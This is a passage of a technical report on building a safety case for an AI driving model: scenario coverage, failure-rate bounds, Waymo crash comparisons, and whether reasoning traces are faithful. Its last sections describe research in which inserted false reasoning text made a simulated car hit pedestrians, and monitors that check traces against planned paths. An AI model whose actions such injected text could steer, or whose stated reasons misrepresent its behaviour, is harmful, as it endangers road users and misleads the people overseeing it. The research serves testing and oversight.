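The lower limit of 50 has little downside for the automaker and allows for the uncertainty in the sample, but it wouldn't help the feature pass the severity criterion. Priyadershi and Frtunikj calculated the 11.8% by pooling all eight disturbances, so the figure stays the same whatever noise limit the automaker chooses. The automaker needs a separate figure for noise at or below 50.

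The safety case also needs an estimate of how often the trigger occurs. If one in a thousand approaches to a stop signal had images this noisy, and 2.9% of those led to a severe error, there would be about 29 severe errors per million approaches. This is only a count of bad plans. A car makes several new plans every second, so one bad plan may do no harm if the next corrects it, but noise that lasts all night could spoil every plan on the approach. The study can't show which would happen because it was open-loop, meaning the car never acted on the model's output.

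The entry should record other gaps in the evidence as defeaters. The evidence covers one model and one dataset, and neither paper tested a distilled or compressed version. The disturbances changed pixels independently in each frame, whereas a dirty lens spoils the same part of every image. They also did not include rain, which is in the example ODD. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call the 15% budget reasonable but arbitrary, and note that they had no data on collisions or broken traffic rules, so *D* is a proxy for harm.

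The two papers also give different sources for the scene types. *Lost in Fog* derives them from the model's explanations of the clean clips, while the later paper attributes them to labels supplied with the dataset. If they came from the explanations, a clip might not count as a stop-signal scene if the model missed the stop sign even in the clean version. The papers also differ on harmless rewording. *Lost in Fog* treats it as negligible, but the later paper reports that 71% of changed explanations kept the same type of action and describes many of them as paraphrases. An automaker that wants to rely on either figure should repeat the analysis with human labels, which it can do because the model and the clips are public.

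### Uncertainty estimates and public weights

An automaker would like to know when a model's output is uncertain. In the later paper, Priyadershi and Frtunikj argue that the usual ways to estimate a network's uncertainty require access to its weights or retraining it, and that a company building in someone else's model can do neither. They conclude that an automaker has to treat the model as a black box and measure how it responds to disturbances. Closed models often do limit automakers in this way, but the same paper describes Alpamayo R1 as having open weights. When they wrote it, the licence was the bigger obstacle, since NVIDIA still restricted that model to non-commercial use. The licence change of August 2026 largely removed that obstacle.

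An automaker with the weights can try all three methods the paper mentions. It can build an ensemble by fine-tuning several copies of the model on different parts of its data, then measure how much their paths differ. It can use Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run, and measure how much the path moves, though it may first have to fine-tune the model to cope with the missing parts. It can also add an evidential head, an output layer trained to estimate the model's own uncertainty.

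For an ensemble of *M* copies, a simple measure of disagreement is the average spread of the paths around their mean:

U = (1/64) Σₜ √((1/M) Σₘ ‖pₘ,ₜ − p̄ₜ‖²)

Here pₘ,ₜ is the position that copy *m* plans for point *t*, and p̄ₜ is the average of those positions across all the copies. *U* might be 0.2 m on a familiar street and 3 m on a foggy roundabout. Even without fine-tuning, the automaker could start Alpamayo's action expert from different samples of random noise and compare the resulting paths.

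Low disagreement doesn't prove that a plan is safe. All the copies start from the same weights, so they may all have missed the same thing in training and agree on the same wrong path. The automaker therefore has to check that *U* rises when the model makes mistakes, using its own labelled clips that include conditions such as low sun and wet roads.

Running several copies in the car would also be difficult, because even the small Alpamayo 2 Edge needs at least 160 ms for one plan. There is no real-time deadline in the data centre, so the automaker could run five copies there on a year of fleet recordings and send the clips on which they disagree most to the engineers looking for triggers.

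## How much of real driving the tests cover

Even a careful list of triggering conditions omits some situations that occur on the road. The third premise of the example safety case is that the tests cover the situations the cars will meet, including those not on the list. Engineers can estimate how much they have missed, but not for situations rarer than a certain threshold.

### Known and unknown scenarios

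ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios in an ODD by whether they are known to engineers and whether they make the car behave dangerously. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) number the four areas as follows in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The examples are for the city feature.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a cyclist crosses in daylight and the car gives way | Area 2: a cyclist rides out of low sun and the car doesn't slow down |
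| Unknown | Area 4: a street market that the engineers never considered, which the car handles well | Area 3: a lorry carrying a load of traffic lights, which the car tries to obey |

The standard aims to reduce the risk from areas 2 and 3. Engineers have to find a scenario in area 3 before they can do anything specific about it.

Engineers may know about a scenario, but whether it is hazardous depends on the model. If the automaker retrains its model, a scenario can move from area 1 to area 2 while the safety case still lists it as safe.

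### From a description to an exact test

Engineers start with a functional scenario, which describes a situation in words, such as "a cyclist crosses at a junction". They turn it into a logical scenario by giving each quantity a range. The cyclist might ride at 2 to 8 m/s, the car might approach at 20 to 50 km/h, and the sun might be 0 to 20 degrees above the horizon. A simulator needs a concrete scenario, which fixes every value, for example at 5 m/s, 42 km/h and 4 degrees.

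*The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), a set of concrete scenarios from German motorway recordings, describes two ways to find scenarios. Experts can derive them from an ontology, which makes gaps easier to spot but may produce scenes that don't happen in real life. Engineers can also group recorded drives into types. These scenes are realistic but leave out anything that wasn't recorded.

### What "coverage" can mean

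An automaker that claims 95% coverage could mean 95% of its scenario list, of the parameter ranges, or of the driving its cars will do.

de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, measure coverage of a list. They combine scenario categories *C*, such as a left turn, with tags *L*, such as rain, and require *n* examples of each pairing. If *N* is the number of examples found, then

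coverage = Σ min(n, N) / (n × number of tags × number of categories)

Suppose the automaker wants ten examples of each pairing. It has 30 left turns in rain and 12 at night, but only eight cyclists crossing in rain and two at night. Coverage is (10 + 10 + 8 + 2) / 40 = 75%. Examples beyond ten don't count, so the extra left turns don't make up for the missing cyclists. But the formula checks one tag at a time, so a database could reach 100% without any examples of a cyclist crossing at night in the rain.

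de Gelder and colleagues tried this on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. They extracted more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories, and every pairing had at least ten examples. They also checked how much of the recorded driving time fell into any of the ten categories, and about 25% did not. Adding one more category, for cars with no vehicle ahead, would have brought this figure to 100%. A team can therefore reach full coverage by adding a category so broad that it says little about what the car has to do.

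The number of concrete scenarios needed to cover parameter ranges grows quickly with the number of parameters. Testing every combination of ten values each takes 1,000 scenarios for three parameters and 100 million for eight. The noise-limit study of Alpamayo R1 tested one parameter at four levels.

How much of real driving the tests cover depends on how often each type of scene occurs. *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) sorted 113,767 segments of simulated driving, about 1,100 hours, into classes. Under one scheme, 15 of the 175 classes that appeared accounted for three-quarters of the segments. Under the most detailed scheme, 3,702 classes never appeared. A few weeks of test drives could therefore include the types of scene that make up most driving time but miss most of the possible classes.

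### What a run of passes proves

Suppose each test has the same unknown chance *p* of failing, and the tests are independent. The chance of passing all *n* is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

If the example automaker simulates 5,000 left turns across traffic without a failure, the bound is 3/5,000, or one failure in about 1,700 turns. Ten thousand cars that each make ten such turns a day would make 100,000 turns a day, so the test result is compatible with up to 60 failures a day.

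Even that is too optimistic if the tests aren't independent. The 5,000 turns might be 50 variations on each of 100 recorded junctions. If the variations of a junction tend to pass or fail together, the automaker has something closer to 100 tests, and the bound rises to 3%.

The same formula gives the distance a fleet must drive to show that it has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The latest official US figure, in NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, is 1.02 deaths per 100 million miles for the first half of 2026. This counts deaths, and some crashes kill several people. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) has 39,254 deaths in 36,297 fatal crashes, or 1.08 per crash. At that ratio, the 2026 figure corresponds to about 0.94 fatal crashes per 100 million miles:

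n ≈ 3 / (0.94 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 320 million miles

A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 15 mph would take about 24 years to cover the required distance. One fatal crash during that time, whoever caused it, would raise the required distance to about 500 million miles.

The distance depends on the choice of human benchmark. Most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so a driver's risk per mile of being in a fatal crash is higher than the number of fatal crashes per mile. NSC, the US National Safety Council, reproduces an NHTSA count of 55,620 drivers in those 36,297 crashes. A fleet counts every fatal crash involving one of its cars, so the fair comparison is with drivers involved, which reduces the distance to about 210 million miles. But the UN rules compare the system with a competent and careful human, and 30% of the deaths in 2024 were in crashes with an alcohol-impaired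 driver. Leaving out those deaths, without adjusting the mileage, brings the distance back to about 300 million miles.

### Estimating what nobody has seen

These bounds concern failures of any kind. To estimate how much is missing from a scenario catalogue, engineers can use a method that Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) traces it to their wartime work on the Enigma cipher. If *N₁* is the number of types seen exactly once in *n* observations, the chance that the next observation is a new type is about

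N₁ / n

The reasoning is that if we remove one observation from the sample at random, its type is missing from the rest only if it appeared exactly once. The share of such observations is N₁/n.

Suppose the automaker sorts 20,000 recorded city scenes into types, and 60 types appear only once. About 0.3% of future scenes should then belong to types that aren't in the catalogue. If 35 types appear twice, the usual approximate margin, 2√(N₁ + 2N₂)/n, is about 0.1 percentage points. If a fleet encounters 100,000 scenes a day, about 300 of them would belong to unlisted types, though most would probably be harmless.

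The result depends on how finely engineers divide the scenes. In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to sort highD scenes into 64, 128 or 253 categories. They then added an imaginary category of a given rarity and simulated how many scenes they would need for a 95% chance of seeing every category at least once.

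| Rarity of the added category | 64 categories | 128 categories | 253 categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,853 | 29,986 | 35,773 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,544 | 35,549 | 39,144 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 296,881 | 301,999 | 296,292 |

Most of these numbers are close to 3 divided by the rarity, since the chance of missing something *n* times in a row follows the same formula as the chance of *n* passes. The first row jumps because the finer catalogues already contained categories rarer than 1 in 1,000. The network learned from 9,841 scenes, and a category seen once among them would need about 3 × 9,841 ≈ 29,500 scenes.

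Roßberg and colleagues had about 14,000 scenes, too few to rule out having missed a category that occurs in 1 in 10,000 scenes. They had also selected roughly equal numbers of scenes with lane keeping, left lane changes and right lane changes, so the category frequencies don't match those on a real motorway. An automaker that wants to estimate exposure has to keep these maneuvers in the proportions in which they occur on the road.

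One example of a condition may not be enough to test it. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) adapts the Good-Turing method by setting a minimum number of examples, so its estimate covers conditions with too few examples as well as those with none.

Engineers can also count new kinds of failure instead of new scenes. If a team keeps checking its estimate of how likely new kinds of failure are, and stops testing once the number looks low enough, it may stop when the estimate is low only by chance. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derive an upper bound on this probability that remains valid however often the team checks, and they tried it on records of AI coding agents. The basic method assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use, which hand-picked driving scenarios are not, but the paper extends it to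 samples that differ from real use in a known way.

### Why rare, varied events defeat both methods

If there were 10,000 different hazards, each occurring in one scene in 100 million, together they would affect one scene in 10,000. A test of 100,000 scenes would find about ten, probably all different. The Good-Turing estimate would then be that one scene in 10,000 contains a new hazard, which is correct. But fixing all ten would remove only a thousandth of the risk.

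With 100 such hazards, their combined rate would be one in a million scenes, and a test of 100,000 scenes would find none of them about 90% of the time. The Good-Turing estimate would then be zero, and the 3/n bound would be 3 in 100,000, or 30 times the true rate. Engineers could not use either figure to work out what to fix. A large fleet that met 100 million scenes a day would encounter one of these hazards about 100 times a day.

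More testing lowers the numbers slowly. It also has to start again, at least in part, whenever the automaker retrains the model.

### What a large fleet can show

Waymo, the US robotaxi company, has driven enough miles without a human driver to measure its injury crashes directly. By June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million such miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same places.

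| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row means about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance can affect a count this low, but even the upper end of a 95% range, about nine crashes, would be roughly 85% below the benchmark.

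Waymo weights the human crash figures towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and leaves out motorways. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police, but doesn't adjust the rates for serious injuries or airbag deployments. The benchmark includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it describes average human driving, an easier standard to meet than careful and competent driving. Waymo publishes the underlying crash reports and mileage so that others can repeat the analysis. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found fewer crashes than with human drivers. It used about 50 million driverless miles and its own judgement of which crashes the police would have recorded.

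This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in far fewer injuries than average drivers on the same streets. It doesn't yet show whether the same is true of deaths, because Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate result on fatal crashes. The analysis also covers no motorway driving and hardly any snow. According to Quartz (2026), outside analysts also point out that the cars stay on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

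Waymo pools the data from all its software releases, because splitting the mileage by release would leave too few crashes to compare. Its cars had nine crashes that injured cyclists, about one every 30 million miles. If an update doubled that rate, the company could expect two in the next 30 million miles instead of one, and couldn't tell whether the extra crash was just bad luck. A low average crash rate can also hide a particular fault, as Waymo's recalls show.

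Another automaker can't use this record as evidence for its own car, because the record measures how Waymo's whole system performed, including its sensors, maps, software, remote assistants and choice of streets. The example automaker would share almost none of these. It also couldn't use the record of another company's Alpamayo-based car if either company had retrained the model. Waymo evaluates each new release against acceptance criteria before approving it, rather than relying on past mileage, and later uses the crash record to check that the process works.

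The automaker can still use Waymo's methods and human benchmarks. Waymo's breakdown by crash type is useful for setting targets, because a target based only on the overall average would hide differences between types. At intersections, Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles against 404 expected, but in front-to-rear collisions it had 88 against 169 expected.

### Test scenes the model may have trained on

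An automaker without a fleet has to rely on recorded and simulated scenes. A model may do well on these because it trained on them, and if its developer hasn't disclosed the training set, nobody else can rule that out.

NVIDIA offers its public driving dataset for both training and evaluation. The 1,434 clips in the open-loop test of Alpamayo 2 Super come from this dataset, and the 913 scenes in the AlpaSim test were reconstructed from it, according to NVIDIA. Without access to the 115,000 hours of training data, an automaker can't check whether they include the clips used in these tests or other clips from the same drives. Developers normally keep test clips out of the training data, and nothing here suggests that NVIDIA did otherwise.

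The public evidence shows overlap between the datasets used for training and testing, but not whether individual clips appear in both. KE:SAI trained its small model mostly on NVIDIA's public data, plus about seven hours of AlpaSim's training scenes, then tested it in AlpaSim. Its training and test scenes therefore come from the same collection too. The difference is that KE:SAI lists its data, so an outsider can check for shared clips.

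The AlpaSim challenge uses a private leaderboard as its held-out test, according to *Lao Siji* (2026), a project that adapts the driver-assistance software openpilot. This makes it harder for entrants to tune their models to the test, but it can't show what data a downloaded model was trained on before the challenge began.

The automaker's best remedy is to record new scenes. NVIDIA published Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026, so the model's training data can't include anything recorded in September. The model may still have trained on the same junctions a year earlier, so the automaker should include streets that have changed since then, such as those with new roadworks. The automaker also has to keep its own test drives out of the distillation data. If it cuts one drive into 20-second clips and divides them at random, nearly identical scenes will end up in both the distillation data and the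 test set, so it should reserve whole drives and whole junctions for testing.

The automaker could also use new recordings as a rough test for memorisation, by comparing the model's path error on NVIDIA's public clips with its error on new clips that match them in speed, weather and type of road. An error of 2.0 m on the public clips and 2.6 m on the new ones would suggest that the public scores overstate the model's performance, though a poor match between the clips could produce the same gap.

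### Why a model has to drive in its tests

An open-loop test replays a recording of a human's drive regardless of what the model plans. Each new frame puts the model back on the human's path, so small errors can't build up. At 50 km/h, a car heading half a degree off course drifts sideways about 12 cm per second. In a closed-loop test, a model that never corrected this error would drift a metre in about eight seconds.

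Other traffic is also fixed in a recording. NVIDIA points out that if the model changes lanes, a vehicle in the next lane may continue along its recorded path without reacting. Alpamayo 2 Super and its predecessor scored almost the same in NVIDIA's open-loop test but about 9% apart in AlpaSim. Neither test clearly separates the two models, but a reader who saw only the open-loop result could easily conclude that they drive the same.

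In closed-loop tests, other traffic doesn't always react to the model. In the AlpaSim challenge track that *Lao Siji* used, the model controlled its own car while all other road users followed the recording. If the model brakes earlier than the human driver did, a car replaying its recorded path may hit it from behind, and the simulator counts a collision that a real driver would have avoided. *AETHER* (2026), which describes a simulator with reactive traffic and pedestrians, reports that tests with replayed traffic systematically attribute such collisions to the planner under test. Replay can also make the model look too good, because it doesn't show how the model's manoeuvres might startle other drivers.

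### How well simulation predicts the road

Simulated images have to affect the driving model as real ones would. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of the images. Its developers ran the same driving models through AlpaSim with two image generators, one that reconstructs recorded scenes and one that creates images with a generative model. They kept the traffic, physics and starting positions the same, so any consistent difference in driving comes from the images. But the models could drive the same way with both generators and still drive differently on real roads, so this test can't replace a comparison with real driving.

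*Cam2Sim* (2026) compares a research car's drive on one public urban road with two simulations built from recordings of that drive, one plain and one that looks more like the camera images. The driving model only controls steering, and the scene reconstruction focuses on parked vehicles, so the method would need much more work before it could support claims about cyclists and oncoming traffic.

For Alpamayo, the most important comparison is still missing, because there is no fleet crash rate to set beside the AlpaSim scores.

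An automaker can run its own comparison and apply the 3/n rule to the simulator. Suppose its cars make 30 dangerous mistakes on a test track, and the simulator reproduces all 30. It could still miss up to about 10% of such mistakes. If the automaker has only five real failures to compare, the simulator could miss up to 45% (calculated exactly, because the 3/n rule is too rough for such small numbers).

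### The case for simulation and shared databases

Even an imperfect simulator can test situations that a fleet rarely meets. A fleet that had fatal crashes as often as human drivers do would have one only about every 70 million miles. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its own software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. Simulation also lets engineers test an old and a new model in exactly the same scene.

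Shared databases spread the cost of finding rare scenes. They also let an authority test two manufacturers on the same scenarios, which is harder if each company chooses its own. De Gelder and colleagues developed their coverage measures in SUNRISE, an EU-funded project, as part of work on testing for type approval. But once a database is public, developers may train on it, and the tests then measure how familiar a system is with those scenes. A database also reflects the places where its scenes were recorded, so tests based on German motorways provide little evidence of how a system will handle pedestrians in Madrid.

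A database is most useful when it records how often each scene occurs. The automaker can then multiply the number of encounters by the upper bound on the failure rate. The numbers below are invented and cover a million kilometres of city driving, with a new scene every 500 metres.

| Scene | Encounters | Simulated runs, all passed | Upper bound on failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn across traffic | 200,000 | 5,000 | 120 |
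| Cyclist in low sun | 500 | 3,000 | 0.5 |
| Tram-only street | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Types not in the catalogue (0.3%) | 6,000 | 0 | 6,000 |

More runs with cyclists in low sun would barely change the total, although the automaker might still want them because those failures could kill someone. More left turns and a first set of tram tests would help much more. The last row, with 6,000 scenes, is by far the largest. Most of those scenes are probably harmless, but engineers can't simulate a type of scene until they have found it on the road.

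The automaker can use the Level 2 version of the city feature to record real driving. Ten thousand cars that each drive 30 km a day would cover about 110 million km a year with a human supervising. The recordings would still miss some of the hardest driving, because people tend to switch off a driver-assistance feature when the road gets difficult. A Level 4 car would have to handle those stretches itself, so the automaker also needs recordings from when the feature is off.

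## Whether the model's stated reasons count as evidence

Scenario tests record what a car does. Alpamayo also writes a reason for its planned path, and the example automaker would like to use those reasons as evidence. If the trace gives a pedestrian as the reason for stopping and the car stops, engineers seem to have seen both the right behaviour and the right reason for it. The optional sixth premise of the safety case is that the reasons in the trace are the actual reasons for the car's behaviour.

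### Four properties of a trace

If the car slows before a zebra crossing and its trace gives a pedestrian as the reason, engineers can check four things about that stated reason.

| Property | In the example | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| It is true of the scene | A pedestrian is at the crossing | Compare the trace with the video |
| It matches the path | The planned path slows down | Compare the trace with the path |
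| It causes the path | A different trace, with the same images, would have led to a different path | Replace the trace and plan again |
| Writing it improves the driving | The model drives better than one trained without traces | Run both models through the same tests |

A trace can have some of these properties without the others. If the trace reports a pedestrian who isn't there and the car brakes, the trace is false, but it matches the path and may well have caused it. If the pedestrian is real but the car slowed for a red light behind the crossing, a trace that mentions the pedestrian can be true and match the path without having caused it. Training a network to write reasons can also improve its driving even if the path never depends on the words. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, call reasoning "functional" if it improves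 performance and "faithful" if it reflects how the model chose its action.

In a design review before release, engineers might cite the model's reasoning traces to argue that it slows for pedestrians and not for an accidental cue, such as the stripes on the road. That argument holds only if the traces are true, match the path the model outputs, and cause the model to output that path.

A monitor in the car compares each reasoning trace with the model's planned path and raises an alarm when they differ. The traces must be correct, or the monitor would check the path against a wrong instruction. They must also match the path most of the time, or the alarm would sound almost constantly, but they don't need to have caused the path.

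A crash investigator mainly needs to know what caused the car's behavior, and the model's reasoning trace can be evidence of that even when what it says about the road is false. If the model wrote that the lane was clear when it was not, and the car failed to brake because of that sentence, the investigator has found the fault.

None of these uses depends on whether writing traces improves the driving, though that question matters when the automaker decides if the traces are worth the computing time.

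### NVIDIA's case for its traces

NVIDIA's argument starts with the training labels. According to *Alpamayo-R1*, explanations in earlier driving datasets often described the scene without linking it to what the car did, or cited causes that appeared only later in the recording. NVIDIA designed its own labels to avoid both faults by pairing each decision with its visible causes. Its engineers expect a model trained on such labels to reason about the causes of its own actions while driving. For Alpamayo 1.5, they added reinforcement learning (training by reward), partly to make the reasoning trace and the path agree.

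If the model's stated reasons can serve as evidence, an engineer can read them and check them against the video. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey by NVIDIA staff, calls for reasoning "explicit enough to be supervised and audited".

Even good labels don't guarantee that the model's stated reasons affect the path it plans. A label gives an annotator's account of why a human driver slowed down. The network learns to write similar sentences and plan similar paths, but it could learn to do both from the images, without the path depending on the sentence. Tang and colleagues recognise this risk and recommend intervention tests, in which a change to the reasoning should change the action predictably and a change to irrelevant text should not affect it.

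### Replacing the trace

Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber ran this kind of test in the simulator CARLA for *VLADriveBench* (2026). They replaced Alpamayo 1.5's trace with their own text and kept the images, the car's motion and the random seed the same. As a check, they also put the model's own trace back in, and the path stayed exactly the same.

Researchers inserted the sentence "Stop for the pedestrian in the lane because it is blocking the lane" into the model's reasoning trace for a scene with an empty city street and a green light. The distance the model planned to cover in two seconds fell by 0.35 m on average. A similar sentence about a stationary car reduced it by 0.39 m, and one about a clear road increased it by 0.08 m. The differences accumulated in closed-loop tests, where the vehicle had covered 20 m less than normal after 5.9 seconds of false traces about a stationary car.

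Nguyen and colleagues then put obstacles in the simulated road and inserted the clear-road sentence at every step. The car hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four runs and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four. It never hit a stopped car that filled the lane. When the model used its own traces, the car stopped every time. Four runs per obstacle is a small sample, but the results suggest that false text can override the camera input when an obstacle takes up little of the image.

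The same method gave a very different result for ORION, another open driving model. ORION's text agreed with its speed choices in 74% to 100% of cases, depending on the scene and distance, and this agreement was generally higher than Alpamayo 1.5's. But when the researchers inserted text about a pedestrian blocking the lane, ORION sped up from an average of 6.5 m/s to 8.2 m/s. When they replaced each part of its reasoning with the word "depicts" repeated 150 times, it slowed to 3.5 m/s. ORION's speed therefore depended on the text, but not on what the text meant. Its reasons usually match its path because it derives both from the same images.

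At the South Korean university KAIST, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, edited traces for 349 real driving events from NVIDIA's public dataset. Any change of wording might move the path slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase. If *D* is the average distance between two paths, the effect of an edit is

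Δ = D(edited, original) − D(paraphrased, original)

They also blanked the cameras, to see how far the path moved when the model had no view of the road.

| Change | Effect on Alpamayo 1 | Effect on Alpamayo 1.5 | Alpamayo 1.5, relative to blanking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the trace | 0.22 m | 0.005 m | 0.2% |
| Replace it with dots and line breaks | 0.03 m | 0.10 m | 3% |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.07 m | 0.48 m | 14% |
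| Negate the decision | 0.10 m | 0.60 m | 18% |
| Rewrite it as a different decision | 0.48 m | 0.64 m | 19% |
| Blank the cameras | 3.24 m | 3.28 m | 100% |

Changing Alpamayo 1.5's stated reasoning had at most 19.46% of the effect of blanking the cameras, and Manalu and colleagues conclude that reasoning and driving are only weakly linked. But blanking the cameras is an extreme comparison, because it removes the lanes and the traffic as well as the reason for a decision. Rewriting the decision in the stated reasoning also moved the last point of the path by 2.1 m on average, which is enough to matter when a car is stopping at a crossing.

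The first row may matter more for a safety case. Deleting Alpamayo 1.5's trace moved the path hardly any further than rewording the trace did. The model seems to get almost everything it needs from the images, and the text matters mainly when it contradicts them. A false trace can therefore make the path worse, even though a correct one may contribute little to a good path.

### Why the experiments seem to disagree

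Nguyen and colleagues describe Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning as strongly causal, and Manalu and colleagues describe the link between reasoning and path as weak, but their measurements are compatible. In both experiments, changing the meaning of the reasoning trace moved the path by a few tens of centimetres on average. Nguyen's group tested whether this effect was larger than chance and went in the right direction, while Manalu's group compared it with the effect of losing all vision.

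CARLA's graphics were also unfamiliar to Alpamayo, which learned from real video. Nguyen and colleagues think this weakened the model's vision and gave the text more influence, so they treat the size of their effects as an upper limit. On one empty suburban road, the model's traces cited speed bumps and animals that weren't there, and the car got stuck in all four attempts. With the clear-road text, it finished every time.

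The result also depends on the model version. In the Uber tests, the false pedestrian moved Alpamayo 1's planned position by 0.04 m, about an eighth of the effect on Alpamayo 1.5. Both groups attribute at least part of the difference to reinforcement learning, which was not used to train the published Alpamayo 1 weights.

One experiment contradicts the other two. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 five incompatible traces, including an emergency stop and a left turn, as it drove through a green light. None changed the path, even when the researchers also hid the images and the car's recent motion. The paper compares 13 models on other tasks, but this result comes from a single scene, and they present it only as proof that such a case exists.

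The result is odd even for that scene. With images and motion hidden, the inserted text was nearly the only information left, so a model that responded to text in the other experiments should have shown some effect. The new text may never have reached the action expert, which uses the language model's stored computations and not the words themselves. The Uber group had to run the language model again on each inserted sentence to update those computations. Until someone repeats the masking test on more scenes, the other two experiments are better evidence about Alpamayo 1.5.

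### Left, right and bends in the road

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether unedited traces matched their paths. In 155 scenes, Alpamayo 1.5's trace named a movement to the left or right, and the path ended on the stated side in 71 of them (46%). Random guessing would usually give between 65 and 90 matches, so the stated direction appears to be useless for predicting which side the path ends on.

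The test may have misread many of these paths. It used the sideways position of the last point, without any information about the lane. If a road bends with radius *R*, a car that follows it for a distance *s* ends up about this far to one side of its original heading:

y ≈ s² / (2R)

Alpamayo plans 6.4 seconds ahead, and a car travelling at 36 km/h covers 64 m in that time. On a gentle bend with a radius of 500 m, staying in its lane moves the car about 4.1 m to the side, whereas moving over for a parked van might take only one metre. Judging direction by the last point of the path would therefore count a car that nudges left on a right-hand bend as having gone right. It can also miss a nudge completely if the car has already returned to the middle of its lane.

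*Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), a University of Virginia study unrelated to the RAISE method, describes a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's trace only appeared to contradict its path. The trace read "Nudge left due to the trash bin encroaching into our lane". The lane curved right, so the path ended 6.58 m to the right of the car's original heading, but the car did move left within the lane, from 0.96 m right of its centre to 0.54 m left of it.

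Bends turn left as often as right, so if they are larger than the nudges, they should push the score towards 50%, which is roughly what the KAIST group found for Alpamayo. But the same test gave 66 matches out of 74 for another model, AutoVLA, on roads from the same dataset, so bends don't make the test unreliable for every model. AutoVLA receives driving instructions, and its traces may mostly concern turns at junctions, which are much larger than bends. The KAIST group could check whether bends explain Alpamayo's score by measuring each path from the lane centre and separating nudges from turns. For now, an automaker shouldn't cite 71 out of 155 as the rate at which Alpamayo's traces match its paths.

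Some mismatches between trace and path are real. The KAIST group used an image editor to remove the object that a trace had named, then ran the model again. In one case, the nudge described in the trace changed from right to left, but the path stayed about the same.

### How often the traces are true

In the Virginia study, Yu and colleagues collected 150 pairs of traces and paths from Alpamayo 1.5 in AlpaSim. Human annotators first judged each trace without using the path. To count as reliable, a trace had to agree with the scene, propose a safe manoeuvre and give a reason that made sense.

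Only 100 of the 150 traces passed. Of the other 50, 43 made a claim that the images didn't support, such as placing a vehicle ahead when it was in the next lane. The pass rate was 61 out of 75 for lane keeping and 40 out of 52 for following a vehicle, but only 16 out of 42 for lane changes and 3 out of 8 for yielding. The traces were least reliable in some of the situations where an engineer would most want an explanation. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so the overall rate doesn't describe everyday driving.

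The annotators then compared the 100 reliable traces with their paths, and 26 didn't match. They also judged whether each path was safe.

| | Unsafe paths | Safe paths | Share unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace and path match | 2 | 72 | 3% |
| Trace and path don't match | 7 | 19 | 27% |

If the nine unsafe paths had fallen at random among the 100, seven or more would have landed in the mismatched group about one time in a thousand. So a mismatch is a warning sign, at least in this sample. But one annotator labelled most of the pairs alone, and a second independently checked only ten.

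The unreliable traces limit how useful the warning can be. Of the 17 unsafe paths in the full set of 150, eight came with unreliable traces and two matched a reliable trace. Even a perfect comparison, restricted to reliable traces, would have caught only the remaining seven.

### A monitor that compares trace and path

Yu and colleagues built several monitors that make this comparison automatically. The simplest converts the trace and the path into labels such as "turn left" and checks that they agree. A second version gives the trace and the path's coordinates to a language model, which scores their consistency from 1 to 5. The best version also uses the road layout. It takes possible routes from a detailed map, picks the one that the path follows most closely, and gives the language model the car's distance from the lane centre at each point.

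| Monitor | Mismatches caught (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | Typical time per check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Coordinates only, Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | Not measured |
| With lane data, Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |
| With lane data, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| With lane data, Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| With lane data, Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |

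Lane data improved the results with all four language models, mostly by reducing false alarms on bends. The main obstacle to using the monitor in a car is the time each check takes. At 50 km/h, a car travels 52 m while DeepSeek's model checks one plan. Jev returns a probability for each possible score and generates no text. It is fast enough, but it raised false alarms on 22 of the 74 matching pairs. It also ran on a remote server, and a safety monitor can't depend on a mobile connection.

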